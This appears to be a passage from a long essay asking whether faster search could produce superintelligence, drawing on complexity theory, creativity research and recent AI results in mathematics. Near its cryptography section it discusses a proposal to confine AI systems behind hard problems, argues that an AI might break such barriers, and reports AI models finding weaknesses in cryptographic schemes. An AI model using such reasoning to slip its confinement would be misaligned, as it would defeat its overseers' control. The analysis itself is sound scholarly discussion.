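The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues have a different reason for rejecting a fixed space. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, begins with seven billiard balls on a table. It takes four numbers to describe each ball's position and momentum, so 28 numbers describe the whole table. The table's edges limit the values of these numbers. A physicist can therefore define every state the balls could be in before anyone hits one. Physicists call this set of states the *phase space* and need it to write down laws of motion.

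The possibilities open to life seem impossible to list in advance. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, give the example of the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish level in the water. It evolved from the lungs of early fish after water got into some of those lungs. To describe this change, a biologist needs a new variable, buoyancy control, that had no place in a description of lungs. Once there were swim bladders, a worm could evolve to live inside one. Kauffman calls the set of next steps open to a system at a given moment the *adjacent possible*. This set changes each time the system takes a step, as *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) explains.

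An earlier paper, *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), contrasts this with tossing a coin 10,000 times. There are 2^10,000 possible results, but anyone can say what they are before the first toss. Nobody can say in advance what new uses existing organs will acquire through evolution.

Kauffman extends the argument to human inventions by asking for all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. With the additions that Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, make, the reasoning runs as follows:

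1. The number of uses is indefinite, because it depends on what else exists. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265.
2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.
3. One use does not follow from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell you that its corners can crack coconuts.
4. So no algorithm can list all the uses.
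5. So no algorithm can search for a new one.

Kauffman and Roli also claim that the uses do not even form a mathematical set. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) conclude in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that algorithms cannot improvise with the objects around them as organisms do, and that therefore no ordinary computer can achieve general intelligence.

The first three steps are plausible. The fourth is doubtful, because things without a natural order can still be listed, as people are in a telephone directory. A list of all possible 200-character texts would be finite, and it would include every use that can be described in that length. Kauffman and Roli consider a similar objection, in which the uses are rare points in a huge space at some lower level of description. They reply that someone would first have to know which features of the world matter, and that this becomes clear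 only after a use has appeared. They have a point, because the text "short an electrical connection with it" was among the possible strings of letters in 1265, but no reader at the time could have told it from nonsense.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic without also listing false ones, yet computers still find and prove new truths of arithmetic. A searcher needs to be able to produce another candidate and recognise a good one, but does not need to be able to produce them all. Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's. They grant that people can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed, although no model will cover everything. A search could go on indefinitely in the same way.

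They support step 5 with a story about a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. If its program already states that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, the robot can deduce what to do, which they do not count as discovery. Without these facts, it has to try actions at random, and if the solution takes several steps, it has no sign that it is getting closer.

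But many cases fall between these two. A robot with a physics simulator could drop a simulated coconut onto every object in the garage. Its programmers would have entered shapes, weights and hardnesses, but no uses. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repurpose objects, similarly gives a language model a description of one part of an object and has it list six uses, one normal and five for emergencies, along with the circumstances in which each would fail. One emergency use is to break a lens from a pair of glasses and cut with it. The model's training text describes many uses that people found, so its suggestions may not be new, but nobody had to enter a list of uses for it to choose from. Long chains of steps are a more serious difficulty, because searching through them takes a lot of work, for a person in the garage as well as for the robot.

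Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and not on any internal history. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* answers that a language model's weights, the gigabytes of numbers it acquires in training, are such a history. Their other objection in the paper is that algorithms have no goals of their own. Even if that is true, a searcher can pursue a goal that someone else has set.

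Kauffman and Deutsch cannot both be right on this question. Deutsch thinks that a general-purpose computer could in principle imitate any physical process as closely as one likes. If so, it could imitate a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block, and an algorithm would have improvised after all. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this reply. They maintain that nobody will ever produce the models a machine would need to think in open-ended environments. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) had objected that their earlier book showed only a practical impossibility with present mathematics, not a logical one. Some of Kauffman's allies are similarly cautious. *Biocosmology* (2022) calls laws for the growth of biological complexity "at the very least" a pragmatic impossibility, and notes that others go further.

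Kauffman and Roli have a better case when it comes to probability. Without a list of possible outcomes, they say, nobody can assign probabilities or estimate the error in a forecast. Statisticians can get part of the way without a list. A post on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation describes a newcomer who asks people in a town to name its best restaurant. At first every answer is new, but new names become rarer as the newcomer keeps asking. I. J. Good, of the ultraintelligent machine, published a formula for such cases that grew out of his work with Turing:

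chance that the next answer is new ≈ n₁ / N,

where N is the number of answers so far and n₁ is the number of restaurants that exactly one person has named. If twenty people have answered and five restaurants have come up only once, the chance is about a quarter. The newcomer needs no directory of restaurants, but the town does have to stay the same while the questioning goes on. In evolution and technology, a discovery can open up many others, as if each answer caused new restaurants to be built. An estimate of this kind may therefore hold for the next few discoveries in a field and fail badly over a century.

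Kauffman's papers also contain an argument about the number of possibilities, which is easy to confuse with the argument about whether they can be listed. There are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. If each of the universe's 10^80 particles made a new one every 10^-43 seconds, making them all would take about 10^120 times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli give 10^37, which does not match their inputs, but the conclusion still holds.) These proteins, like the possible shapes of a single protein, form a definite list that is far too long to work through.

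### Boden and the rules of the space

The philosopher Margaret Boden accepts that there are spaces of ideas but thinks creative people sometimes go outside them. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she distinguishes *exploratory* creativity, which finds new things within a conceptual space, from *transformational* creativity, which changes the space. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) describes a transformation as a change to a field's "enabling constraints", the assumptions that determine which ideas make sense in it.

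One of Boden's main examples is benzene, a molecule with six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. Chemists in the mid-nineteenth century thought of carbon atoms as joining in chains, but no chain explained benzene's behavior well. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms form a ring. Someone searching only through chains would never have found this structure, however fast they worked. If the most important discoveries are like this one, a machine that merely searches faster will miss them.

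Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, replied by writing Boden's theory out in symbols. The main components are these, with benzene as an illustration:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the benzene case |
|---|---|---|
| U | The universe of all possible concepts | Every molecular structure, and everything else |
| R | Rules for what belongs to the conceptual space, C | Carbon atoms form chains |
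| T | Rules for moving from one concept to another | Add an atom or move a bond |
| E | Rules for judging a concept's value | Whether the structure explains the chemical data |
| L | The language in which R, T and E are written | A notation for rules about molecules |

Two further components, called interpreters, turn written rules into procedures. One of them applies R to the universe and picks out the conceptual space, which Wiggins writes as

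C = ⟦R⟧(U).

The other applies T, working outward from a blank concept. Exploration means using T to move through C in search of something that scores highly under E.

Separating R from T shows two ways a search can get stuck. If C contains nothing good, the searcher has to change R. If C contains something good that T never reaches, a better T would find it. An expert organist and a beginner harmonising a tune in the style of Bach work under the same rules, but the expert has a much better T. Boden's transformations are changes to R, such as Kekulé's change from "chains" to "chains or rings".

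Wiggins then points out that R and T are strings of symbols in the language L, so a search can change them by moving from one string to another. This upper search has the same parts as the lower one, but it goes through L instead of U and has its own rules R_L, T_L and E_L, written in a further language. A change passes the upper test, E_L, if the new rules let the searcher reach at least one new concept that is valuable under E. Kekulé's change passes because chemists wanted a structure that explained the data both before and after it.

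This makes transformation look less special. Changing R might add only one dull concept to the space, while exploring under the existing rules might find something wonderful in a remote part of it. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) observes that a bias in how people search sometimes keeps them out of a region that no rule forbids. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) adds that whether creativity counts as exploration or transformation depends on the starting point. A chemist who already knew about rings before working on benzene would only have been exploring.

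AI researchers have since built the upper search. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) has a language model split a problem's conditions into fixed requirements, H, and assumptions it may change, R. An ordinary attempt at a problem P draws a solution s from p(s | P, H, R). The transformational version first draws new assumptions R′ from p(R′ | P, H, R) and then a solution from p(s | P, H, R′). It keeps R′ only if the task stays equally hard at its core and R′ allows a really different group of solutions.

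Wiggins does answer Boden on one point, since a transformation can be the same sort of process as a search. But his work cannot be used to prove premise 1, because he assumes it in his first axiom, that U contains all possible concepts. The upper search could do without that axiom, because it runs through strings of symbols, which certainly form a definite set. But then it has the same problem as Borges's library, that hardly any of the strings are worth reading.

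The upper test causes more difficulty because it takes its standard from E, which works for benzene but not for discoveries that change people's idea of what a good answer is. Composers who gave up traditional harmony wrote pieces that were failures by the old standard, and many musicians went on using that standard. Wiggins leaves changes to E for later work, along with the question of what happens if the upper search needs a search above it. The levels need not go on forever, since a program that can rewrite any part of itself doesn't need a separate language for each level. But each level adds computation. If it takes a thousand candidates to find out whether one set of rules is any good, trying a thousand sets takes a million.

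### Searching without a list

Evolution produced eyes, wings and brains without a list of possible organisms. It can also run faster in organisms with shorter generations. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks that contained citrate, a chemical the bacteria normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or some fifteen years, one population began to feed on the citrate. An accidental copy had put an existing gene next to a switch that works in oxygen, giving an old part a new use, much like the swim bladder. At 25 years per generation, the same number of human generations would take nearly 800,000 years.

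The bacteria could evolve the ability sooner without anyone listing the possible mutations, so it can still be possible to search faster through possibilities that cannot be listed. The experiment also supports part of Kauffman's argument. When Lenski's team restarted evolution from frozen samples, the ability appeared again only in bacteria from later generations, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations. Some steps have to come before others, so even a very large number of searchers working in parallel cannot take them all at the same time.

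Human history is further evidence that discovery can speed up without a list of possibilities. Deutsch notes that people capable of creating new explanations made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, then rapid progress in recent centuries. He blames early cultures for suppressing any new behaviour in children. This explanation is largely speculation, since such treatment would leave few traces, but the archaeological record clearly shows the slow pace. If he is right that people's brains were already good enough, discovery sped up enormously without any improvement in them, which also counts against assuming that a better brain is enough for fast progress.

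The argument for very fast progress can therefore work with a weaker premise 1, on which a searcher can always produce more candidates and the successful ones lead to others. But without a definite set of candidates, there is no N to put into Yudkowsky's formula. Unlike the thief, who knows that five and a half hours will be enough to open the strongbox, someone looking for a new kind of engine has no limit on how long the search could take, and thinking faster does not provide one.

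## Why speed alone does not search a large space

Suppose the possibilities form a definite list, as premise 1 requires. A machine that tries candidates a million times as fast can exhaustively search for a target only about 20 bits longer in the same time, since 2^20 is about a million. If a thief needs five and a half hours to try every combination on a strongbox with four ten-digit dials, a thief a million times as fast could try every combination on one with ten dials in the same time. With an eleventh dial, the search would take more than two days. A million thieves working in parallel at the original speed would face the same limit.

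If a test shows only whether a candidate is right or wrong, finding a 100-bit target may take 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. At a billion trials a second, this takes up to 40 trillion years, and a machine a million times faster would still need up to 40 million years. But if the searcher can test each bit separately, it needs at most 200 trials, two for each bit, which a machine running only a thousand trials a second would finish within a fifth of a second.

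Most practical problems fall somewhere between these extremes. The parts of an engine affect one another, so an engineer can't design each one separately, but not every part affects every other. Suppose the 100 bits form five groups of 20, and the searcher can test each group separately. The search then takes at most 5 × 2^20 trials, or about 5.2 million. At one trial an hour, that would take up to about 600 years, while a searcher a million times faster would finish in just over five hours. The extra speed makes this search practical because testing the groups separately has already greatly reduced the number of trials.

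The same pattern appears in how work grows with problem size. In the table below, a machine that can handle problems with at most 100 parts becomes a million times faster.

| Steps needed for n parts | Largest problem after the speed-up |
|---|---|
| n | 100,000,000 parts |
| n² | 100,000 parts |
| n³ | 10,000 parts |
| 2^n | About 120 parts |

Under premise 4, a machine may search either faster or better than people. In a large space with no usable structure, searching faster achieves almost nothing. Most of the advantage has to come from searching better, by finding or exploiting structure.

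### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that needs to know nothing about a problem except how to check an answer. It looks through programs that might produce the answer, instead of through the answers themselves. Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can pick them all out in advance, so a searcher who ran one program at a time could get stuck on a useless one. Levin's method shares out the running time:

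1. Write every program as a string of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. In round k, run each program of length l, up to length k, for 2^(k − l) steps. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share.
3. Test whatever the programs produce, and stop if an answer passes.
4. Otherwise start round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

A hypothetical language has only three programs, A, B and C, whose codes are 0, 10 and 110. Only C solves the problem, and running and testing it takes 8 steps.

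| Round | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 56 |

C finishes in round 6, after a total of 109 steps. In general, if a program of length l solves the problem in t steps, Levin's search takes at most about 4 × 2^l × t steps, or 256 in this example. This bound holds because the code in step 1 limits round k to at most 2^k steps.

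The factor 2^l depends on the program, not on the size of the problem. So for any problem whose answers a computer can check, no algorithm beats Levin's search by more than a constant factor, however large the problem is. Factoring is one such problem, because a computer can quickly check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Levin's search is therefore the fastest possible way to factor large numbers, up to a constant factor, although nobody knows how fast that is.

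The constant makes the method useless in practice. A program of 23 characters, at seven bits a character, is 161 bits long, so the constant is 2^161, or about 3 × 10^48. A machine a million times faster offsets 20 of those bits. A programming language in which the same program took only 30 bits would save 131, so a good representation can help much more than speed. Levin's search also needs a test that a computer can run, and nobody has written one for a good explanation of dark matter, let alone one for a superintelligence.

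### Finding one program among all of them

In a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Husfeldt calls it a fallacy to think that a computer working through the whole Library of Turing will find a superintelligence sooner or later. His example is a 23-character program that prints "Hello, world!" in the language Lisp. A computer that had checked a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would still be checking 13-character programs, and a million such computers would have reached only those with 16 characters.

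Husfeldt admits that there are other ways to search. Evolution found the human brain by small steps over hundreds of millions of years, so some path through the library leads from simple brains to Einstein's. But Husfeldt objects that nobody knows how to recognise this path or follow it efficiently. To repeat evolution on a computer, people would have to simulate whole environments and all the brains in them. Husfeldt also thought that AI research was heading the wrong way, and called machine learning an unlikely route because it did not try to model how minds work.

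Haggstrom agrees that good programs are extremely rare and that exhaustive search is hopeless. But the fact that people write useful programs shows that the Library of Turing, the space of possible programs, has structure. Programmers reuse parts that worked before, and a small change to a program often has a small effect. Haggstrom sees no reason why this library should be harder to navigate than the library of genomes in which evolution found the brain. People can also make "clever macro-moves" that evolution cannot, such as replacing a whole component at once. Haggstrom does not say which kind of AI would succeed, but thinks there is a good chance of superintelligence before 2100.

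They also disagreed about copying a brain. Bostrom had written that once researchers could simulate a tiny brain, such as that of a roundworm with 302 neurons, larger brains would be a matter of scaling. Husfeldt answered that scaling was the whole problem. Haggstrom replied that copying a brain is not a search, so the work should grow roughly in line with the size of the brain. In the comments, Husfeldt agreed that it need not grow exponentially, but offered a rough estimate to show that it could still be too much:

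- A brain has about 10^9 neurons, and if every one can affect every other, each update takes 10^18 operations.
- At 100 updates a second, simulating Einstein would take 100 billion ordinary computers.

A commenter pointed out that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, which cuts the estimate by a factor of a million, to 100,000 computers. This one fact about how brains are wired saved as much as a machine a million times faster would have. Husfeldt's figure for neurons is too low, since a human brain has nearly 10^11, but correcting it makes the saving even larger.

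Machine learning has since provided a way to follow a path through the library. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights. During training, a computer measures how wrong the network's answers are and calculates, for all the weights at once, whether raising or lowering each one would reduce the error. It then changes them all slightly and repeats the process. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, which take up about 2.8 trillion bits. No search could try every possible setting of those bits, but the training took only about 100,000 rounds of changes.

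Husfeldt suggests that one might, for example, ask a program that matched Einstein's brain to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's models. Nobody has shown that the same approach leads to superintelligence. But Husfeldt's doubt about machine learning was a poor guide to the following decade, and Haggstrom's refusal to bet against any approach has held up better. Husfeldt did admit that he could be wrong, and that he was staking civilisation's future on the difficulty of a problem that nobody could define.

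### Why no search works on every problem

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to support the pessimists. It concerns searches that test candidates one at a time and never repeat one. Let f be a rule that gives every candidate a score, and let d be the list of scores a searcher sees in its first m tests. The theorem is that the sum

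Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all possible rules f,

is the same for every search method a. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than testing candidates at random. A method that moves toward better scores does no better than one that moves toward worse ones.

Suppose there are ten candidates, each either good or bad. There are then 2^10, or 1,024, possible problems. If the first five candidates are good, 32 of those problems remain. The sixth candidate is good in 16 of them and bad in the other 16, so five successes in a row provide no information about the next candidate.

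The theorem assumes that the space has no structure on average, which describes the actual world very badly. Almost all the rules in the sum are patternless, meaning that the shortest description of one is the whole list of scores. Real problems are not a random sample of these rules. The lift of an aeroplane wing depends on physical laws that fit on a page, and a slight change to the wing's shape usually changes the lift only slightly. People also learn from experience, which would be impossible if real problems were like the average over all problems.

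William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that evolution could not have produced living things without a designer. Haggstrom objects that Dembski assumes, without saying so, that the space of genomes has no structure. The AI researcher François Chollet also used the theorem in his case against an intelligence explosion.

The theorem does establish that any searcher that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than random guessing on others. Its success therefore depends on assumptions that happen to fit the problems it meets. Humans got some of these assumptions from evolution and many more from science. A superintelligence would need them too, and could perhaps learn better ones. But in a space with no structure, each of its guesses would be no better than a random one.

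### What hardness rules out

Computer scientists define the difficulty of a search more precisely. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. *NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

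Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, makes this the basis of an argument against fears of superintelligence. Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI laboratory when it started in 2013, argues that "intelligence" has no definition that would let anyone prove what an intelligent machine can do. Hardness does have such a definition, and it applies to problems regardless of what tries to solve them. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, and so is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit. Since such problems turn up everywhere, Adams expects them to limit an AI just as they limit people. Engineers could add further limits by making an AI solve a hard problem before it could do anything dangerous.

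The claim about definitions is too strong, since Hutter's theory does define intelligence mathematically. But Adams is right that some limits hold for any machine, and AI systems have recently proved several of them. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that an OpenAI proof settled how fast a computer can multiply two large grids of numbers, an operation on which much of computing depends. For grids of width n, the number of steps grows as n to the power 9/4, and no algorithm can improve on that exponent. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school.

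Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out less than Adams suggests. It rules out a polynomial-time method that solves every instance of the problem exactly. Someone who needs a good answer to one particular instance may not need such a method. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest, using about 136 years of processor time. Trying every route would have been impossible even for a few dozen points.

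Mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, whether or not P = NP. Yet computers have beaten world champions at ordinary chess since 1997, because they only had to play better than their opponents. Similarly, deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard, but Anthropic's models produced a 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As Haggstrom wrote in reply to Husfeldt, people can do "a lot of wonderful things" without a fast method for NP-hard problems. These limits also apply to humans, so they do little to show that a machine could not get far ahead of us.

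Hard problems often become manageable if an approximate answer is enough, but not always. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Since the 1990s, computers have been able to get at least 87.8% of the maximum in polynomial time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that this implies that, for many problems, getting even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is NP-hard. For the network problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 87.8% of the maximum unless P = NP.

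Husfeldt's essay also appeals to hardness, citing two conjectures in a footnote, P ≠ NP and the *exponential time hypothesis*. The second concerns a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to determine whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. There are 2^n settings, so a machine a million times faster can exhaustively search problems with only about 20 more variables in the same time. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero.

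It is false. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time that OpenAI's algorithm needs. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the average contribution of each variable to the exponent shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the two versions in OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search whenever the problem has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 particles. The result overturned a central conjecture about search, but it did not speed up any search that people could run.

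Computers could already do much better than exhaustive search on 3-SAT. The best earlier algorithms took about 1.31^n steps, which for 100 variables is roughly 5 × 10^11, compared with 10^30 for exhaustive search. Husfeldt's remark that nobody knows anything better than exhaustive search for many hard problems was too pessimistic about 3-SAT even when he wrote it.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the core algorithm without human input, in 14 million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. Fourteen million blind guesses would be too few to try every 24-bit string, which is about three characters of a Lisp program. The model must have used its output far more efficiently, by reasoning from mathematics that people already knew. A faster machine could also do this reasoning sooner, so speed can help a searcher find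 structure, even though it is a poor substitute for structure.

Other AI results have changed Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP itself. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

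Adams's main example of a barrier that intelligence can't overcome is cryptography, and in April 2026 Adams wrote that "serious people are (mostly) not worried" about AI making it obsolete. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gives more reason to worry. Researchers at each company, working separately, discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

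This does not show that NP-hard problems are easy. Much of the internet depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. It relies on a few problems such as factoring large numbers, and nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard. A code also has to be hard to break for almost every key, but a problem can be NP-hard because of a few hard instances. Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that AI could therefore find shortcuts in encryption even if P ≠ NP. They add that a proof of P = NP might not provide a shortcut fast enough to use. The companies have not named the affected methods or explained the attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the attacks break those methods completely or only weaken them somewhat.

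The statement still weakens Adams's proposal to use hard problems to confine AI systems. Engineers would have to choose particular problems, and they would be confident in their choices largely because human experts had failed to solve them. An AI might succeed where the experts had failed, as the models at both companies did.

For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's models weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, with an attack that Anthropic made public in July. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of bits of security. If a method had 128 bits, the attack would leave about 64, reducing the work by a factor of about 2 × 10^19. A computer a million times faster would have removed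 only 20 bits. Green, a cryptographer, also notes that the model invented no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which a fast and patient searcher should be good at. The designers could restore HAWK's security by doubling the size of its keys, but larger keys would sacrifice the efficiency it was built for.

The same model made much less progress against AES, the standard method for encrypting data when both sides already share a key. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds. The model slightly improved a 2013 attack on a version weakened to seven rounds, but the attack would still take 2^89 operations. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) repeats an old remark that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". Factoring has plenty of mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit, while AES is mostly muddle because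 its designers wanted a nearly correct key to look just as wrong as any other.

The quantum attack on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November fits this pattern. Lattices are regular grids of points that underlie much post-quantum cryptography, and the attack applies to some that have extra structure. Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer and does not weaken methods based on lattices without that structure. Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the theory behind cryptography, concludes that the field's foundations are not crumbling.

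Cryptographers work hard to remove any structure that could help a searcher. Nobody did this to proteins, batteries or engines, so a searcher can reasonably hope to find more structure in them than in a cipher. How much more has to be established separately for each field and cannot be inferred from the machine's speed.

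## How well AI systems generate new ideas

When there are too many possible ideas to try them all, a search depends on a method for generating good ones. For ideas expressed in words, the usual automated method is now a language model, which can write thousands of research proposals in the time a person takes to write one. This is a large advantage only if the proposals differ from one another and some of them are good.

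### How a language model proposes candidates

A language model writes one token at a time, and the computer draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The probability of a whole proposal x, made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(x) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × p(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

When asked for an idea, a language model draws its answer, token by token, from a probability distribution learned in training. Training first adjusts the model to predict text that people wrote, then usually rewards answers that score well with people or automatic tests. Almost all of the Library of Babel has a negligible probability under this distribution, so the model can write sensible proposals without first rejecting trillions of nonsensical ones. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens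 more common, which makes the text more surprising, but at high temperatures it stops making sense.

Many systems add further steps. The model may reason at length before answering, criticise its own draft and revise it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built a system for proposing research on language models. On each topic, it worked as follows:

1. It collected up to 120 relevant papers.
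2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas, with a few of the papers and the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt.
3. It discarded any idea too similar to an earlier one.
4. It ranked the rest in a tournament, with a language model choosing the better idea in each pair.

### Why many samples can contain few ideas

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers. One generator proposes all of them equally often. Another has ten favourites, which it proposes 9% of the time each, and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 990. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the average number of different answers in n draws is

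Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ], summed over all the answers.

| Draws | Different answers, even generator | Different answers, generator with favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 639 |

Each of the 990 neglected answers comes up about once in 9,900 draws from the generator with favourites and once in 1,000 draws from the even one. If the only good answer is among them, the generator with favourites has to draw about ten times as fast to find it in the same time on average.

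Existing models also produce some ideas more often than others. Of the 4,000 ideas that the 2024 system wrote on each topic, only about 200 were not near-duplicates, even though its prompt included an instruction to avoid repetition. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), four models found 144 different ways to solve a set of 20 mathematics problems, and the total rose to 167 after a second run and 177 after a third. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), models had to choose novel combinations of three research topics or methods. Claude included the same method, a tool for interpreting neural networks, in 43% of its combinations, and Gemini included it in 26%. Choosing at random gave the most variety, so variety is easy to get if quality doesn't matter.

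### Whether models only recombine

A more sweeping objection is that a language model can only recombine what was in its training data, however many samples it produces. Jeffrey Heninger gives a careful version in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*. He defines the *span* of the set of ideas as every thought anyone has ever had, plus every recombination of those thoughts and their parts. The term comes from linear algebra, where the span of some vectors is everything you can get by scaling and adding them. For example, if two arrows lie flat on a table, every combination of them also lies flat on it. Heninger claims that people sometimes have ideas outside the span and that neural networks never do.

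Each layer of a network combines the outputs of the layer before it, so Heninger concludes that the final output must be a recombination of the network's design, its training data, its prompt and perhaps some random numbers. Heninger supports the claim about people with a historical example. In 1977 Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children, who until then had used a few hundred gestures with their families and friends. It had 400 pupils by 1983. When an American linguist came to help in 1986, she found that the children had invented a language with its own grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under a decade by searching through possible gestures.

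The analogy with vectors is loose, as Heninger admits. Each layer of a network also applies a non-linear function, which can produce vectors outside the span of the original ones. For example, squaring each number in (1, 2, 3) gives (1, 4, 9), which is not a multiple of (1, 2, 3).

A bigger problem is that the span depends on what counts as an element. The span of letters includes every book that anyone will ever write in English, while the span of whole theories is much smaller. Heninger's chess example has this problem. Programs advanced the pawn at the edge of the board more often than grandmasters did, and the grandmasters later learned to do the same. Heninger counts this as a recombination of known moves, which the programs found by calculating further ahead than people can.

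But by that standard, much human novelty is recombination too. Hyperbolic geometry, one of Heninger's examples of an idea outside the span, keeps most of Euclid's assumptions and replaces the one about parallel lines. Kekulé's benzene ring put ordinary carbon atoms into a familiar shape. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal et al., 2024) quotes the view that every idea is just "a new combination of old elements".

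Heninger replies that there are often too many lower-level combinations to search. This is a better objection, but it is about how good the generator is, and it applies to people as well as machines. The Nicaraguan children presumably did not try gestures at random. Evolution had given them brains that pick up and produce language easily, and training gives a model a similar head start.

To find out whether a machine can do more than recombine existing ideas, researchers could train one only on material from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Heninger would be surprised if, by 2050, a model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism, or if one trained to fit classical physics to data invented quantum mechanics. For the test to be fair, researchers would have to define recombination beforehand, because otherwise critics could describe any success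 that way. A failure would also mean little without a human comparison, since nearly every physicist alive in 1900 failed to invent quantum mechanics. Researchers can't use famous discoveries to test the leading models this way, because the models' training data already describes those discoveries.

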